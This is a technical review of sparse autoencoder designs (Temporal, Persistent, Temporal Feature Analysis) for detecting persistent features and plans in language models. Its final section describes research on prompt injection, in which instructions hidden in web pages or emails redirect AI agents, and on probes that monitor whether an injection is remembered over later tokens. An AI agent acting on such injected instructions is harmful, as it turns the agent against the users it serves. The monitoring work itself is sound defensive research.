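Some features in the codes persist across tokens. In an early example, *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries on a one-layer transformer. They split the activity of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of which responded to a kind of text, such as Hebrew, legal language or DNA sequences. These context features showed that a dictionary can represent a property of a whole passage even though it is applied to one token at a time.

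One of the larger dictionaries also had over a hundred features for the word "the", each in a different context. A context can last for a page while the dictionary divides it among features that are each active at one kind of token. In a mathematical passage, one feature might mark "the" and others the symbols. None would stay active for long, so someone looking for a single lasting feature would miss the mathematical context they share.

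In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that are active on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Many researchers had suspected that these dense features were accidents of training. To test this, Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense features from the activations at layer 25 and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned hardly any dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other features, the new SAE learned dense features as before. The dense features therefore reflect something in the model's activations.

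However, a dense feature need not stay active for long. If a feature were active at a random 20% of tokens, its runs would average $1/(1-0.2)=1.25$ tokens. Some of the dense features Sun and colleagues found switch on and off with each word. One, active on 16% of tokens, promotes words that begin with "R", and others follow the part of speech.

Other features change gradually. Sun and colleagues found some that track the distance from the start of the context, paragraph or sentence. They identified these features by the signal along each feature's direction instead of by its activation, reasoning that the direction could encode position even where the signal is too weak to activate the feature. Position is useful at every token, so a model would benefit from repeating it in every activation vector.

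Dense features also tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Feature strengths can't be negative, so the dictionary needs two features to represent both directions along one line. If a model maintains a quantity that fluctuates around its average, the two features will alternate, and measuring how long either one stays active would understate how long the quantity lasts.

The dense features most like plans are in the middle layers. Some are active over long, unbroken stretches of text, but what they respond to varies between texts. One pair of features seemed to follow facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model uses such a direction as a register to keep track of whichever idea is current.

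They tested this by steering the model towards one feature or the other and asking a language model judge which of the two ideas from that text the continuation resembled. For several pairs, steering shifted the continuation towards the idea that the feature had followed in the same text. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, the judge rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear. This rose to between 53% and 80% when the judge instead compared the continuations with passages from other texts that activated the same features.

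Part of that rise would occur even if the features had a fixed meaning, because a continuation shares names and vocabulary with the text it continues. Sun and colleagues accept that the features could stand for something general but hard to describe. If they are right about registers, though, a plan stored in one would be easy to overlook. The feature would be active throughout the passage, but its label would look vague or inconsistent, and a reader would have to work out from each text what the feature represented there.

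### A lasting topic or a lasting plan

The joined sentences show that much of the persistence depends on a continuous document. But breaking up a document removes its topic, style and format all at once, along with any plan that runs through it, so this control can't identify which of these the lasting signals represent. Luo and colleagues later designed an SAE for lasting features, and the slowest ones they describe follow subjects such as cosmology or population studies of cancer, which suggests that topics account for much of the persistence.

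The choice of texts makes plans still harder to find. Luo and colleagues recorded activations while the models processed documents from the Pile, which the models didn't write. A model can predict the next words of a human author's text but doesn't choose them, so there is no reason for a plan to persist once the text departs from it.

Isolating a plan requires texts with the same topic but different planned continuations. The texts must differ before the continuations begin, in something that changes the plan but little else. Sampling several continuations of the same text won't work, because the model's activations depend only on the text so far and are identical until the continuations diverge.

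For example, researchers could request two articles about a volcano, one ending with evacuation advice and the other with tips for visitors. They would then follow both requests with the same paragraphs about how the volcano works. Any feature whose signal differs between the two versions in those paragraphs can't be following the topic or the wording. A second pair of articles, about a flood, would show whether the difference depends on the type of ending, whatever the topic. The table gives invented signals for two features that would both look persistent in an ordinary volcano article ending with evacuation advice.

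| Requested article | Signal for "volcano" | Signal for "evacuation" |
|---|---|---|
| Volcano, ending with evacuation | 9 | 5 |
| Volcano, ending with visitor tips | 9 | 2 |
| Flood, ending with evacuation | 1 | 5 |
| Flood, ending with visitor tips | 1 | 2 |

Even a result this clean could come from memory alone, because the word "evacuation" appears in only one of the two requests. A third request could mention evacuation but ask the model to leave it out. If the signal is just as high, it reflects the word in the request. Researchers would also have to lower the signal and check whether the ending changes. Hanna and Ameisen's definition also requires the plan to affect the text leading up to the ending. The supplied paragraphs can't show this, so the model would have to write them itself in a separate run.

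Ma and Rui's pairs of couplets come close to this design on a small scale, because the required rhyme changes while the subject barely does. On these pairs, the models didn't seem to rely on a copy of the plan at each token of the second line. If longer plans work the same way, the signal for "evacuation" would differ at the end of the request and then disappear until the model used it. $R$ would then be close to zero even though the plan was still in effect.

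## Training neighbouring tokens to share features

Some features of standard SAEs persist even though training does not reward persistence. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) add such a reward in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. Their Temporal SAE is still a per-token dictionary, because it computes each token's code from that token's activation alone, but its training loss includes a term that pulls the codes of neighbouring tokens together. The resulting features follow the subject of a text better than those of standard SAEs. The paper does not test whether these features also follow plans.

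### Two groups of features and three terms

Bhalla and colleagues start from a simple model in which each word a speaker chooses depends on high-level variables, such as the subject and the speaker's intent, and on low-level ones, such as grammatical gender. They assume that the high-level variables stay roughly the same throughout a text and are enough to reconstruct each activation approximately, with the low-level ones supplying the rest.

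The Temporal SAE therefore divides its dictionary into two groups. Of about 16,000 features, the first 20% are high-level and the other 80% are low-level. Write $u_t$ for the high-level part of the code $z_t$, and $W_{\text{high}}$ for the matching columns of the decoder. The reconstruction loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}=\lVert x_t-W_{\text{high}}\,u_t-b_{\text{dec}}\rVert_2^2+\lVert x_t-W_{\text{dec}}\,z_t-b_{\text{dec}}\rVert_2^2$$

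The first term trains the high-level features to reconstruct as much of the activation as they can alone. The second measures reconstruction from the whole code, so the low-level features learn whatever the high-level ones leave out. This nesting comes from the Matryoshka SAE. Bhalla and colleagues gave their Matryoshka baseline the same 20:80 split, so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of the third term, which is new.

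For that term, they load activations in pairs, each consisting of a token and the one just before it, and shuffle the pairs so that a batch of $N$ pairs mixes many texts. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the high-level code of the current token in pair $i$ and that of the previous token in pair $j$. The contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}}}{\sum_i e^{s_{ij}}}$$

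and training adds it to the reconstruction loss with a weight of 1. The first half is small when each current token's code resembles that of its own predecessor more than those of the other predecessors in the batch. The second half does the same in the other direction.

Take a batch of two pairs, one from an article about volcanoes and one from a court ruling. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 between them. Each fraction is then

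$$\frac{e^{0.9}}{e^{0.9}+e^{0.1}}=\frac{2.46}{2.46+1.11}\approx 0.69$$

and its negative logarithm is 0.37. Both halves of the loss average to this value, so the total is 0.74. The table compares this with two other sets of codes.

| High-level codes | Similarity within a pair | Similarity between pairs | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change at every token | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.29 |
| Shared within each text | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
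| Identical everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1.39 |

In this symmetrical case, the loss depends only on the gap between the two similarities. The same is roughly true for a large batch of mostly unrelated texts. Bhalla and colleagues give an approximation in their appendix that puts the loss for such a batch close to a constant minus twice the gap. In a reimplementation, Wang and colleagues divide the similarities by 0.1 before computing the loss, which makes the loss much more sensitive to the gap.

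The last row shows why the loss has to push unrelated codes apart. A term that only pulled neighbours together would be minimized when every token had the same high-level code, which carries no information about the text. Pushing unrelated codes apart gives that solution the highest loss of the three.

The reconstruction loss also opposes constant codes, because the high-level features have to reproduce activations that differ. In one experiment, Bhalla and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with the squared distance between neighbouring codes, which draws those codes together but doesn't push other codes apart. The features didn't collapse, but they became less smooth, and probes recovered the subject and source of a text less accurately. Pushing codes apart may therefore not be essential for preventing collapse in practice, but the full contrastive loss produced more useful features.

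The contrastive term favours features that last within a text and differ between texts, so it penalises high-level features for standing goals, which are active in every conversation. Suppose such a goal accounts for a fifth of each high-level code's squared length. Each similarity $s$ from the example then becomes $0.2+0.8s$. The similarity within a pair rises from 0.9 to 0.92, but the similarity between pairs rises from 0.1 to 0.28, and the loss increases from 0.74 to 0.85. The term would therefore discourage high-level features for something like the reward-model biases that Lindsey and colleagues found in all of a model's conversations, although the low-level group could still represent them.

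### Subject, source and part of speech

Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using texts from the Pile and an average budget of 20 features per token. To find out what the codes contain, they trained probes on questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The probes used a token's code to predict the subject of the question, which question the token came from, and the token's part of speech. Some probes used all the features, and others used only the 1, 5, 10 or 20 most informative.

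Probes on the Temporal SAE were clearly better than those on the standard and Matryoshka SAEs at identifying the subject and the source question, and about as good at identifying the part of speech. The pattern was the same for texts from Wikipedia and a web collection. In the pull-only experiment with five features on Pythia, removing the push lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points for the subject and 10 for the source question.

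Bhalla and colleagues probed the two groups separately and found more information about subject and source in the high-level features than in the low-level ones. Part-of-speech information was about equally available in both. The labels "high-level" and "low-level" therefore describe a tendency, and a feature in the high-level group may still respond to grammar.

Of these results, the grouping by subject is the best evidence that the features learned something beyond the training objective. Identifying the source question is close to the training task, since the contrastive loss rewards codes that are similar within a text and different across texts. But the loss pushes the codes for two chemistry questions apart just as it does those for a chemistry question and a poem, so any similarity between the two questions' codes has to come from the model's activations.

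A variant of the method supports this distinction. Bhalla and colleagues paired each token with a random token fewer than 25 positions back, instead of with its immediate predecessor. Accuracy at identifying the source text rose by 11 percentage points, but accuracy fell by 2 points for the text's subject and by 10 for the part of speech.

The added term reduces reconstruction quality only slightly. In Pythia, the Temporal SAE explained 94% of the variance, compared with 95% for both baselines. In Gemma, it explained 75%, compared with 75% and 76% for the baselines. Automated scores for how well a short description predicts a feature's activity were slightly lower in Pythia and the same in Gemma.

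### How much smoothness proves

The Temporal SAE's high-level features also change more gradually along a text. To measure this, Bhalla and colleagues compute a roughness for each feature $i$ that is active somewhere in a text:

$$\max_t\ \frac{|z_{t,i}-z_{t-1,i}|}{\lVert x_t-x_{t-1}\rVert_2}$$

This is the largest jump in a feature's strength between neighbouring tokens, relative to how much the activation changed, averaged over features and texts.

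| Model and SAE | High-level group | Low-level group | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, Temporal | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Pythia, Matryoshka | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Gemma, Temporal | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma, Matryoshka | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The high-level group is smoother than its Matryoshka counterpart and the low-level group is rougher, but the smoothness of the dictionary as a whole hardly changes. The contrastive loss thus seems to have sorted features by how fast they vary.

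By itself, this result is weak evidence that the features match something lasting in the model. The loss rewards similar high-level codes at neighbouring tokens, so smoother features mainly show that training worked. Smooth signals are also easy to produce. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, got a smooth path through a text by averaging activations over four tokens, but the averaging blurred the boundaries between scenes.

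The measure also keeps only the largest jump, so it can't distinguish a feature that starts once and stays active from one that flickers. A plan that forms abruptly at a line break would therefore look as rough as noise. For example, strengths of 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, 5 and of 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 5 both have a largest jump of 5, and they score the same if the activation changes by the same amount at every step.

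The size of the effect also depends on the measure. Bhalla and colleagues report that on a wavelet measure, which compares fast variation with slow, the high-level group scored 3.85 and the Matryoshka SAE scored 7.94. On a similar measure based on Fourier analysis, the scores were almost equal, at 0.75 and 0.77. The high-level group was also not always smoother than the low-level group. It was rougher in Pythia when Luo and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs on the same layers.

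The contrastive loss also doesn't seem to reduce feature absorption, one cause of gaps in a feature's activity. On a standard benchmark, mean absorption was 0.24 for the Temporal SAE and 0.22 for the Matryoshka SAE, a difference well within the spread of the scores.

The probing results are the best evidence against the objection that smoothness is merely built in by training. Training never used the subject labels, and a dictionary that had become smooth by discarding information would have predicted them less well. The results show that the smoother features carry information about the subject, but that information describes the text so far, and a model can represent it without a plan for what to write next.

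### Spliced texts and steering

To see whether the features change when the content does, Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated texts: a biology question about herbicide, an 1832 letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question about abelian groups. They plotted the eight most active features of the Temporal SAE for Gemma across the sequence. Different features became active at the boundaries, and most were fairly steady within each text, though some rose and fell with each answer option in the biology question. The baselines' top features were noisier or stayed active throughout the sequence.

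Some features stayed active in later, unrelated texts. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model retains earlier context and that the Temporal SAE reveals it. This would be useful because a plan for later text may also be unrelated to the words around it.

The encoder processes each token's activation separately, so whatever keeps a feature active across many tokens must be present in the later activations. Attention may have carried information forward from the earlier text, or the later text may activate the feature on its own. Running the model on the later text alone would distinguish these explanations. If the feature is then inactive, it depended on the earlier text, but it may only carry information about that text rather than represent a plan.

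Steering gives some evidence that the features influence the output. Bhalla and colleagues chose 30 features in Gemma, such as "medical case reports" and "court case citations", and steered with each at strengths from 10 to 15,000. A language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 3 for presence of the concept and from 0 to 3 for coherence. The Temporal SAE achieved a better combination of the two than the Matryoshka SAEs, including a publicly available one. At high strength, its feature for medical case reports still produced a readable case report, while the closest Matryoshka feature produced a long run of repeated digits.

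The comparison puts the public SAE at some disadvantage, because its features had narrower descriptions, which are harder to satisfy. It also tests sustained control rather than planning. Steering normally raises a feature at every token, so a text may stay on the subject only because the steering is reapplied each time. A test for a plan would change the feature at only one early token, as Maar and colleagues did with rhymes.

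In a case study on safety, Bhalla and colleagues applied the dictionary to pairs of responses that people had compared for harmfulness. They averaged each feature over a whole response, then compared the chosen and rejected responses. Rejected responses had more activity in features for crime and violence, as expected, but also in features for formal language and transition words. The formal-language and transition-word features led them to a length bias in the data, with rejected responses averaging 49 tokens and chosen ones 38. The Matryoshka features with the largest differences included "specific bicycle components", which has little to do with harm. Steady features helped here because the task was to summarise finished passages. The case study does not follow a goal through a response.

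### A topic stays, a plan moves on

None of these experiments tests planning. Bhalla and colleagues give the speaker's intent as an example of high-level information, but they never check whether a feature tracks what a model is going to write, or whether changing the feature alters later text. They trained the dictionaries on documents that the models had only read, not written. As future work, they suggest using the features as "state trackers" to detect significant changes in a model's behaviour, which would come closer to following a plan.

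*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a Temporal SAE to track a model's reasoning features during reinforcement learning, on the grounds that reasoning unfolds over many tokens.

The method should help most with a plan that the model represents at every position. When the plan's signal is weak and its feature is active at only some tokens, an ordinary SAE's loss doesn't encourage the encoder to fill the gaps. The contrastive loss does, because neighbouring codes become more alike when both include the plan's feature, so training may adjust the encoder to keep the feature active. However, the number of features that can be active at each token stays the same, so the plan's feature displaces others. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the method to video, notes that the contrastive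 loss competes with reconstruction for this limited capacity.

This training does little for a feature too faint to ever enter the code, because the encoder's cut-off also blocks the training signal to features it leaves out. Even after training, the encoder can't combine evidence across tokens.

The assumption that high-level content stays constant fits topics better than plans. An article about volcanoes keeps the same topic throughout, but a plan forms, moves through stages and ends when the model has carried it out. For example, dictionary features for the stages of a proof should change as the proof advances.

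The loss is less strict than the assumption behind it, though. If each stage lasts 50 tokens, only 2% of neighbouring pairs straddle a boundary, so a feature that is active for only one stage is rarely penalised. The variant that pairs each token with a random earlier one is stricter. If the distance is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 24 tokens, it averages 12.5, and a quarter of the pairs straddle a boundary. That variant would be better at recognising a text as a whole but would more strongly discourage features that track the stages of a plan.

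The high-level group is least suited to representing a plan held at only one position. Suppose the tokens around a newline all have the same four high-level features, equally strong, and the newline has a fifth for the planned rhyme. Its similarity to each neighbour falls from 1 to $4/(2\sqrt{5})\approx 0.89$, and the contrastive loss penalises the drop for both neighbours. The low-level group has no such penalty, so it could represent the rhyme instead. Someone looking for plans only in the high-level features could therefore miss the kind of plan that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku.

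Training on pairs doesn't help with a plan spread over positions, because the encoder still reads one activation at a time.

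## Carrying information forward from earlier tokens

The Temporal SAE uses the order of tokens only during training. Two other designs also use it when they compute a code, so each token's code depends on the tokens before it. In Temporal Feature Analysis, which Lubana and colleagues propose as a remedy for the independence assumption, an attention module uses all the text so far. In the Persistent SAE of Luo and colleagues, each feature has a memory that fades at its own rate. Both designs can represent lasting information more efficiently than a per-token dictionary can, but they still learn by reconstructing the current activation, which limits the plans they can reveal.

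### Separating what context predicts from what is new

Neuroscientists often split a signal into a slow part predictable from recent history and a fast part that is new. Lubana and colleagues do the same with activations, building both parts from a single dictionary $D$.

A linear map and a ReLU first turn each activation $x_t$ into a dense list of feature strengths, $v_t$. An attention module then mixes the lists from earlier tokens into a predicted code:

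$$z^{\text{pred}}_t=\mathrm{Attention}(v_t;\ v_1,\dots,v_{t-1})$$

The current list $v_t$ helps set the attention weights, but the content comes only from earlier tokens. An ordinary sparse encoder codes whatever the prediction leaves over:

$$z^{\text{new}}_t=\sigma\big(D^\top(x_t-D\,z^{\text{pred}}_t)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ keeps only the largest entries. The reconstruction is $D(z^{\text{pred}}_t+z^{\text{new}}_t)$, and training minimises its squared error. The sparsity limit applies only to $z^{\text{new}}_t$, so content that the module can copy from earlier tokens does not count towards it. The underlying prior now requires only the new parts to be independent, and Lubana and colleagues concede that even these may not be.

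The term "predicted" slightly overstates what the module does, because the attention weights depend on $x_t$. The module selects the earlier material that best fits an activation it has already received, rather than forecasting that activation from the past alone.

Lubana and colleagues trained the method on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B. Its reconstructions explain 79% of the variance on web text, the same as the best standard SAEs, and 73% on stories, compared with 72% for those SAEs. The predicted part accounts for 74% to 81% of the reconstruction's length but explains only 11% to 17% of the variance, while the new part explains about 65%.

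These figures can both be right because variance measures differences from the average. A vector that is the same in every activation can add a lot of length without explaining any variance. Some of the predicted part may therefore be common to all activations in the layer, rather than specific to the context of a particular text.

The predicted code also contains real context. Lubana and colleagues scored the predicted and new codes against the slow and fast parts of story activations. The predicted code scored 0.75 for the slow part and 0.18 for the fast part, while the new code scored 0.19 and 0.75. Standard SAEs, scored the same way, fell in between.

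### Stories, dialogue and ambiguous sentences

To test whether the predicted code follows events, Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 short stories with abrupt changes of scene and label where each event began. Predicted codes were much more similar between tokens in the same event than between tokens in different events. The new codes and standard SAE codes showed little similarity between tokens, whether or not they shared an event. When they clustered a story's tokens, the predicted codes produced groups that matched its events, while standard SAEs tended to group tokens by word, for example putting every "and" together.

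Tokens in the same event are also closer together, so a code that drifted steadily through the story would do well on this comparison. Comparing pairs of tokens at equal distances would be a fairer test. Lubana and colleagues' similarity maps are more persuasive because they contain distinct blocks with edges near the event boundaries. A simple moving average would tend to blur those edges.

The dialogue results are similar. Lubana and colleagues applied the method to the first 350 tokens of 1,000 conversations, using the instruction-tuned version of Gemma although they had trained on the base model. In a two-dimensional map of the codes, only the predicted code cleanly separated the user's words from the assistant's. It also followed a fairly straight path through a conversation, scoring about 2 on a measure of how much a curve twists, while the other codes scored 25 to 30. But the speaker,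 like the topic, stays the same over a stretch of text, and a model can represent who is speaking without having a plan.

Garden-path sentences lead readers towards the wrong grammar. In "The old man the boat", for example, "man" is a verb. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat", measuring how similar the verb's codes were to those of the subject and the object. Between the two versions, these similarities barely changed for the predicted code but changed a great deal for standard SAEs. They also clustered the codes within each sentence and report that the predicted codes recover the correct grammar.

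This is the least convincing of the three results. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activation at "man" is the same whether the next words are "the boat" or "smiled at me". The predicted code at "man" depends only on that activation and earlier ones, so it can't show which reading is correct. Lubana and colleagues say both readings must still be available at that point. But the module computes the predicted codes for neighbouring words from much of the same earlier material, which may be enough to keep their similarity stable.

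One experiment tests for a causal effect. Lubana and colleagues assigned an everyday word to each node of a nine-node network, then generated a list of words by walking at random from neighbour to neighbour. After reading enough of the list, Gemma predicts words that follow the network's connections. A map of the predicted codes reproduced the shape of the network, which the other codes captured only in part. They then edited the last token's representation to stand for a different node. Edits using the predicted code changed Gemma's predictions to that node's neighbours for four of the nine nodes, while edits using the other codes did so for none. The predicted code can therefore contain information that the model uses, though the edit failed for the other five nodes.

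### Where a plan would appear

Suppose a model forms a plan at token 50 and carries it in every activation from then on with a strength of 5. No earlier token contains the plan, so at token 50 the sparse code has to supply the full 5. At token 51, if the module gives 20% of its attention to token 50 and the rest to tokens without the plan, the prediction supplies 1 and the sparse code has to supply the other 4. Once 80% of the attention falls on tokens that contain the plan, the prediction supplies 4, and the sparse code may omit the remaining 1.

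The sparse code would thus mark the start of the plan, much as was hoped in the informal argument of 2024. That would help someone watching for new plans, who would have one event to notice instead of hundreds of repetitions. But to tell whether the plan is still active at token 150, they would have to examine the predicted code, which is much harder to read.

In a version that Luo and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, the combined code had about 3,700 non-zero entries per token, nearly all of them from the prediction. Gemma's activations have only 2,304 dimensions. With more active directions than dimensions, many different sets of strengths produce the same vector, so the activation does not determine how strong any one entry should be. A sparse code avoids most of this ambiguity by using few directions. In a predicted code, however, the entry for "evacuation" might track a plan to end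 with evacuation advice, or partly cancel out other entries.

Lubana and colleagues found that the module's attention patterns have a simple structure, which suggests that far fewer directions may matter than the count implies. They propose making the predicted part simple in the same way, instead of limiting how many entries it has. No one has yet shown that a person could read a plan from such a code.

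When a model stores a plan at a newline, the activations between the newline and the rhyme may not contain that plan. If they don't, copying "rabbit" forward into their codes would add a direction that isn't there and increase the error, because the method learns to reproduce those activations. The module should therefore learn not to copy the plan, even though its attention can reach the newline.

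The same reasoning applies to a plan spread over positions. In the earlier example, where the plan is whether two bits agree, an attention module could receive both bits and, with suitable weights, compare them. But until the model itself compares them, $x_t$ does not contain the result, so including it would not reduce the error.

### A memory for each feature

The Persistent SAE of Luo and colleagues is much simpler. Its encoder works like a standard one and computes sparse strengths $a_t$ from the current activation alone. Each feature then updates a state:

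$$h_t=c\,h_{t-1}+(1-c)\,a_t$$

The decoder rebuilds the activation from the states instead of the strengths. Each feature has its own $c$, learned during training, between 0 and 0.999. If $c=0$, the feature behaves as it would in an ordinary SAE. As $c$ approaches 1, the state becomes an average over a longer stretch of text.

This helps most with a lasting signal that enters the code only at some tokens. Suppose a plan has a constant strength of 0.4, but its feature is active only at every second token. An ordinary dictionary represents the plan as 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0. With $c=0.9$, the encoder can instead give the feature a strength of 0.8 when it is active, and the state will settle between 0.38 and 0.42 with no gaps. The plan then uses half as much of the sparsity budget as it would if its feature were active at every token.

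A plan that enters the code only once is much harder to carry forward. At $c=0.99$, a state takes about 69 tokens to fall by half, because $0.99^{69}\approx 0.5$. But the factor $1-c$ also shrinks each input, so one activation of size 1 produces a state of only 0.01. To reach a state of 5 in one step, the activation would have to be 500. Otherwise the feature has to stay active, and even with a strength of 5 at every token, the state takes about 69 tokens to reach 2.5.

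A smaller $c$ doesn't solve the problem, because the state then fades sooner. After $n$ further tokens, an activation of size 1 leaves a state of $(1-c)c^n$, which is largest when $c=n/(n+1)$. For $n=20$, the best $c$ is about 0.95, and the state is still only 0.018.

An encoder could learn to produce very large strengths for slow features, but it would have to do so only at the start of a plan. It has no access to the state, so it can't detect that a feature is already active, and if the plan's signal continued, it would keep adding to the state.

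Reconstruction also discourages the state from carrying a plan that the model has stored at one token. Suppose a newline contains a rhyme feature with a strength of 5 and the following activations contain none of it. If the state is $s$ at the newline, it will be $cs, c^2s, \dots$ at the tokens after it, and each of these adds to the error:

$$(5-s)^2+s^2(c^2+c^4+\cdots)$$

The best choice is $s=5(1-c^2)$, which leaves an error of $25c^2$. With $c=0.9$, this is only 19% less than the error from omitting the feature. With $c=0$, the error is zero. Training should therefore give such a feature no memory, although a reader would want its memory to extend from the newline to the rhyme.

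### How slow the slow features are

In practice, most of the memories are very short. The table shows what the values of $c$ imply.

| Feature | $c$ | Tokens for the state to halve | State after one activation of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median in Pythia-160M | 0.13 | 0.3 | 0.87 |
| 95th percentile in Pythia-160M | 0.44 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Slowest example listed, in Gemma-2-2B | 0.918 | 8 | 0.08 |
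| Illustration above | 0.99 | 69 | 0.01 |

The training setup doesn't seem to explain the short memories. Luo and colleagues started training from values of $c$ between 0.1 and 0.9 and ended with nearly the same distribution. Lengthening the training texts from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median $c$ only from 0.12 to 0.15. Larger models had longer memories, with the median rising to 0.34 in Pythia-12B. Even there, 95% of features had a $c$ below about 0.62, so their states halve in less than a token and a half.

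A small $c$ is not evidence that the model has dropped a signal, because a signal can last in the model without the dictionary needing a memory. If attention has put the topic into every activation, the encoder can detect it afresh at each token, and a long memory does nothing but cause errors when the topic changes. A small $c$ is therefore consistent with the earlier finding by Luo and colleagues that the signals of standard features stay above average for hundreds of tokens.

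The shape of the decay may matter too. A state falls by the same fraction at every step, whereas the measured signals fall quickly at first and then very slowly, so no single $c$ can match both parts of the decline. With $c=0.918$, less than half a percent of a state is left after 64 tokens. The signals that Luo and colleagues measured in ordinary documents fell to about a quarter of their one-token value over a similar distance.

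The ranking of the features still appears to be meaningful. When Luo and colleagues divided the features into five groups by $c$, the signals in the groups with larger $c$ lasted longer. They call the top 1% of features slow and the bottom half fast. Slow features were active relatively often at punctuation and conjunctions, and fast ones at nouns. Some models store plans at punctuation and line breaks, so a slow feature that becomes active there would be worth testing. Luo and colleagues did not look for plans.

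The states of slow features change smoothly along a text, but only because they are averages. On Bhalla and colleagues' roughness measure, the states scored 0.05 in Pythia and 0.03 in Gemma. The strengths $a_t$ that feed them scored 0.21 and 0.26, rougher than the 0.13 to 0.15 of the other SAEs. Because the state responds slowly, finding when a plan begins would require looking at these strengths.

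Adding memory barely reduces reconstruction quality. The Persistent SAE explains 93% of the variance in Pythia and 73% in Gemma, compared with 94% and 73% for a standard SAE. However, its decoder uses more values, because about 500 states are above zero at a typical token, while only about 20 features are newly active. When Luo and colleagues limited the decoder to the 20 largest states, the explained variance fell to 92% and 69%, still close to the figures for the other SAEs.

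Each state carries forward only its own feature, so this recurrence could not connect the "rabbit" features in Haiku's couplet with the "say rabbit" features they promote. Luo and colleagues tried adding such connections to a standard SAE, letting features active at an earlier token correct the reconstruction along other features' directions. Linking features that tend to be active near each other helped only slightly. It helped more to link features with similar directions, but these links mainly refine a feature's own contribution and reveal little about how one idea leads to another.

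### Subjects, and averaging finished codes

To find out what the slow states contain, Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects and trained probes to identify the subject at each token. They scored the probes on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. In Gemma-2-2B, probes using the slowest 1% of features (164) scored 0.80, close to the 0.83 for probes using all 16,384. Choosing features by $c$ worked nearly as well as choosing them using the subject labels.

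A simpler method is to train an ordinary SAE and then average its codes over time. Luo and colleagues tried this with the same recurrence, leaving the encoder unchanged. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B, with a decoder retrained for the averaged codes.

| Codes | Variance explained | Subject score, 1% of features | Subject score, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
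| Averaged, $c=0.5$ | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Averaged, $c=0.9$ | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Averaged, $c=0.99$ | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Averaged, $c$ learned for each feature | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that none of the averaged codes matches the Persistent SAE. This is true if a single set of codes must both reconstruct activations well and concentrate the subject in a few features. The fifth row supports their view that the encoder and memories must be trained together, because adding learned memories to an already trained SAE produced no comparable group of slow features.

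But with all features available, averaging a finished SAE's codes with $c=0.9$ identified the subject better than the Persistent SAE did. The averages reconstruct poorly, but a researcher can keep the original codes for reconstruction and use the averages only to follow the context. This takes little extra compute for anyone who already has a trained SAE, and new designs should have to beat it as a baseline. For plans, it has the same weakness as the recurrence, because averaging over 20 tokens reduces a feature active only at a newline to a twentieth of its strength.

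Luo and colleagues also found groups of features that tend to be active within 16 tokens of each other, such as a group for clinical studies. When a new document began, a feature's partners were more active if the subject stayed the same than if it changed, and this difference lasted for up to 256 tokens. The difference was smaller for the feature itself. A lasting theme may therefore be easier to see in a group of features than in any one of them.

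### Remembering a malicious instruction

The experiment closest to monitoring a plan concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for an AI agent in a web page or email. The agent may act on them only much later, so a monitor has to keep track of them. Luo and colleagues took recordings of Llama-3.3-70B agents working on banking, travel and office tasks, and fed them to a separate model, Gemma-2-2B. They trained probes on Gemma's codes to tell whether the untrusted text had contained an injection. They included only failed attacks so that the probes couldn't rely on the agent's malicious actions.

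The researchers trained each probe at the last token of the untrusted text, then tested it without retraining at positions up to 350 tokens later. Probes on standard SAE codes and fast features did best at the start, but their performance fell towards chance as the distance grew. Slow features retained more of the signal.

Luo and colleagues suggest that this comes partly from the fading state and partly from slow features becoming active again. At the longest distance, the fading state can hardly have contributed unless some features have a much larger $c$ than the examples they list. With $c=0.918$, a state keeps about one part in ten trillion of its value after 350 tokens, and even with $c=0.99$ it keeps only 3%. Most of the signal probably comes from Gemma's later activations. Zeroing all the states at the end of the untrusted text would separate the two sources.

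If the signal does come from later activations, that is encouraging for per-token dictionaries. It would mean that the model carries some trace of the injection forward, or retrieves it repeatedly, and that averaging over time makes the trace easier to detect. Alternatively, the later text itself may differ, for instance because an agent that resisted the attack commented on the suspicious instruction.

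The fast group is also much larger than the slow one, so a probe with 8,192 fast features can fit details of the one token it trains on far more easily than a probe with 164 slow features. Training a probe on 164 random features from a standard SAE, averaged over time, would show how much of the advantage comes from having fewer inputs and smoother codes.

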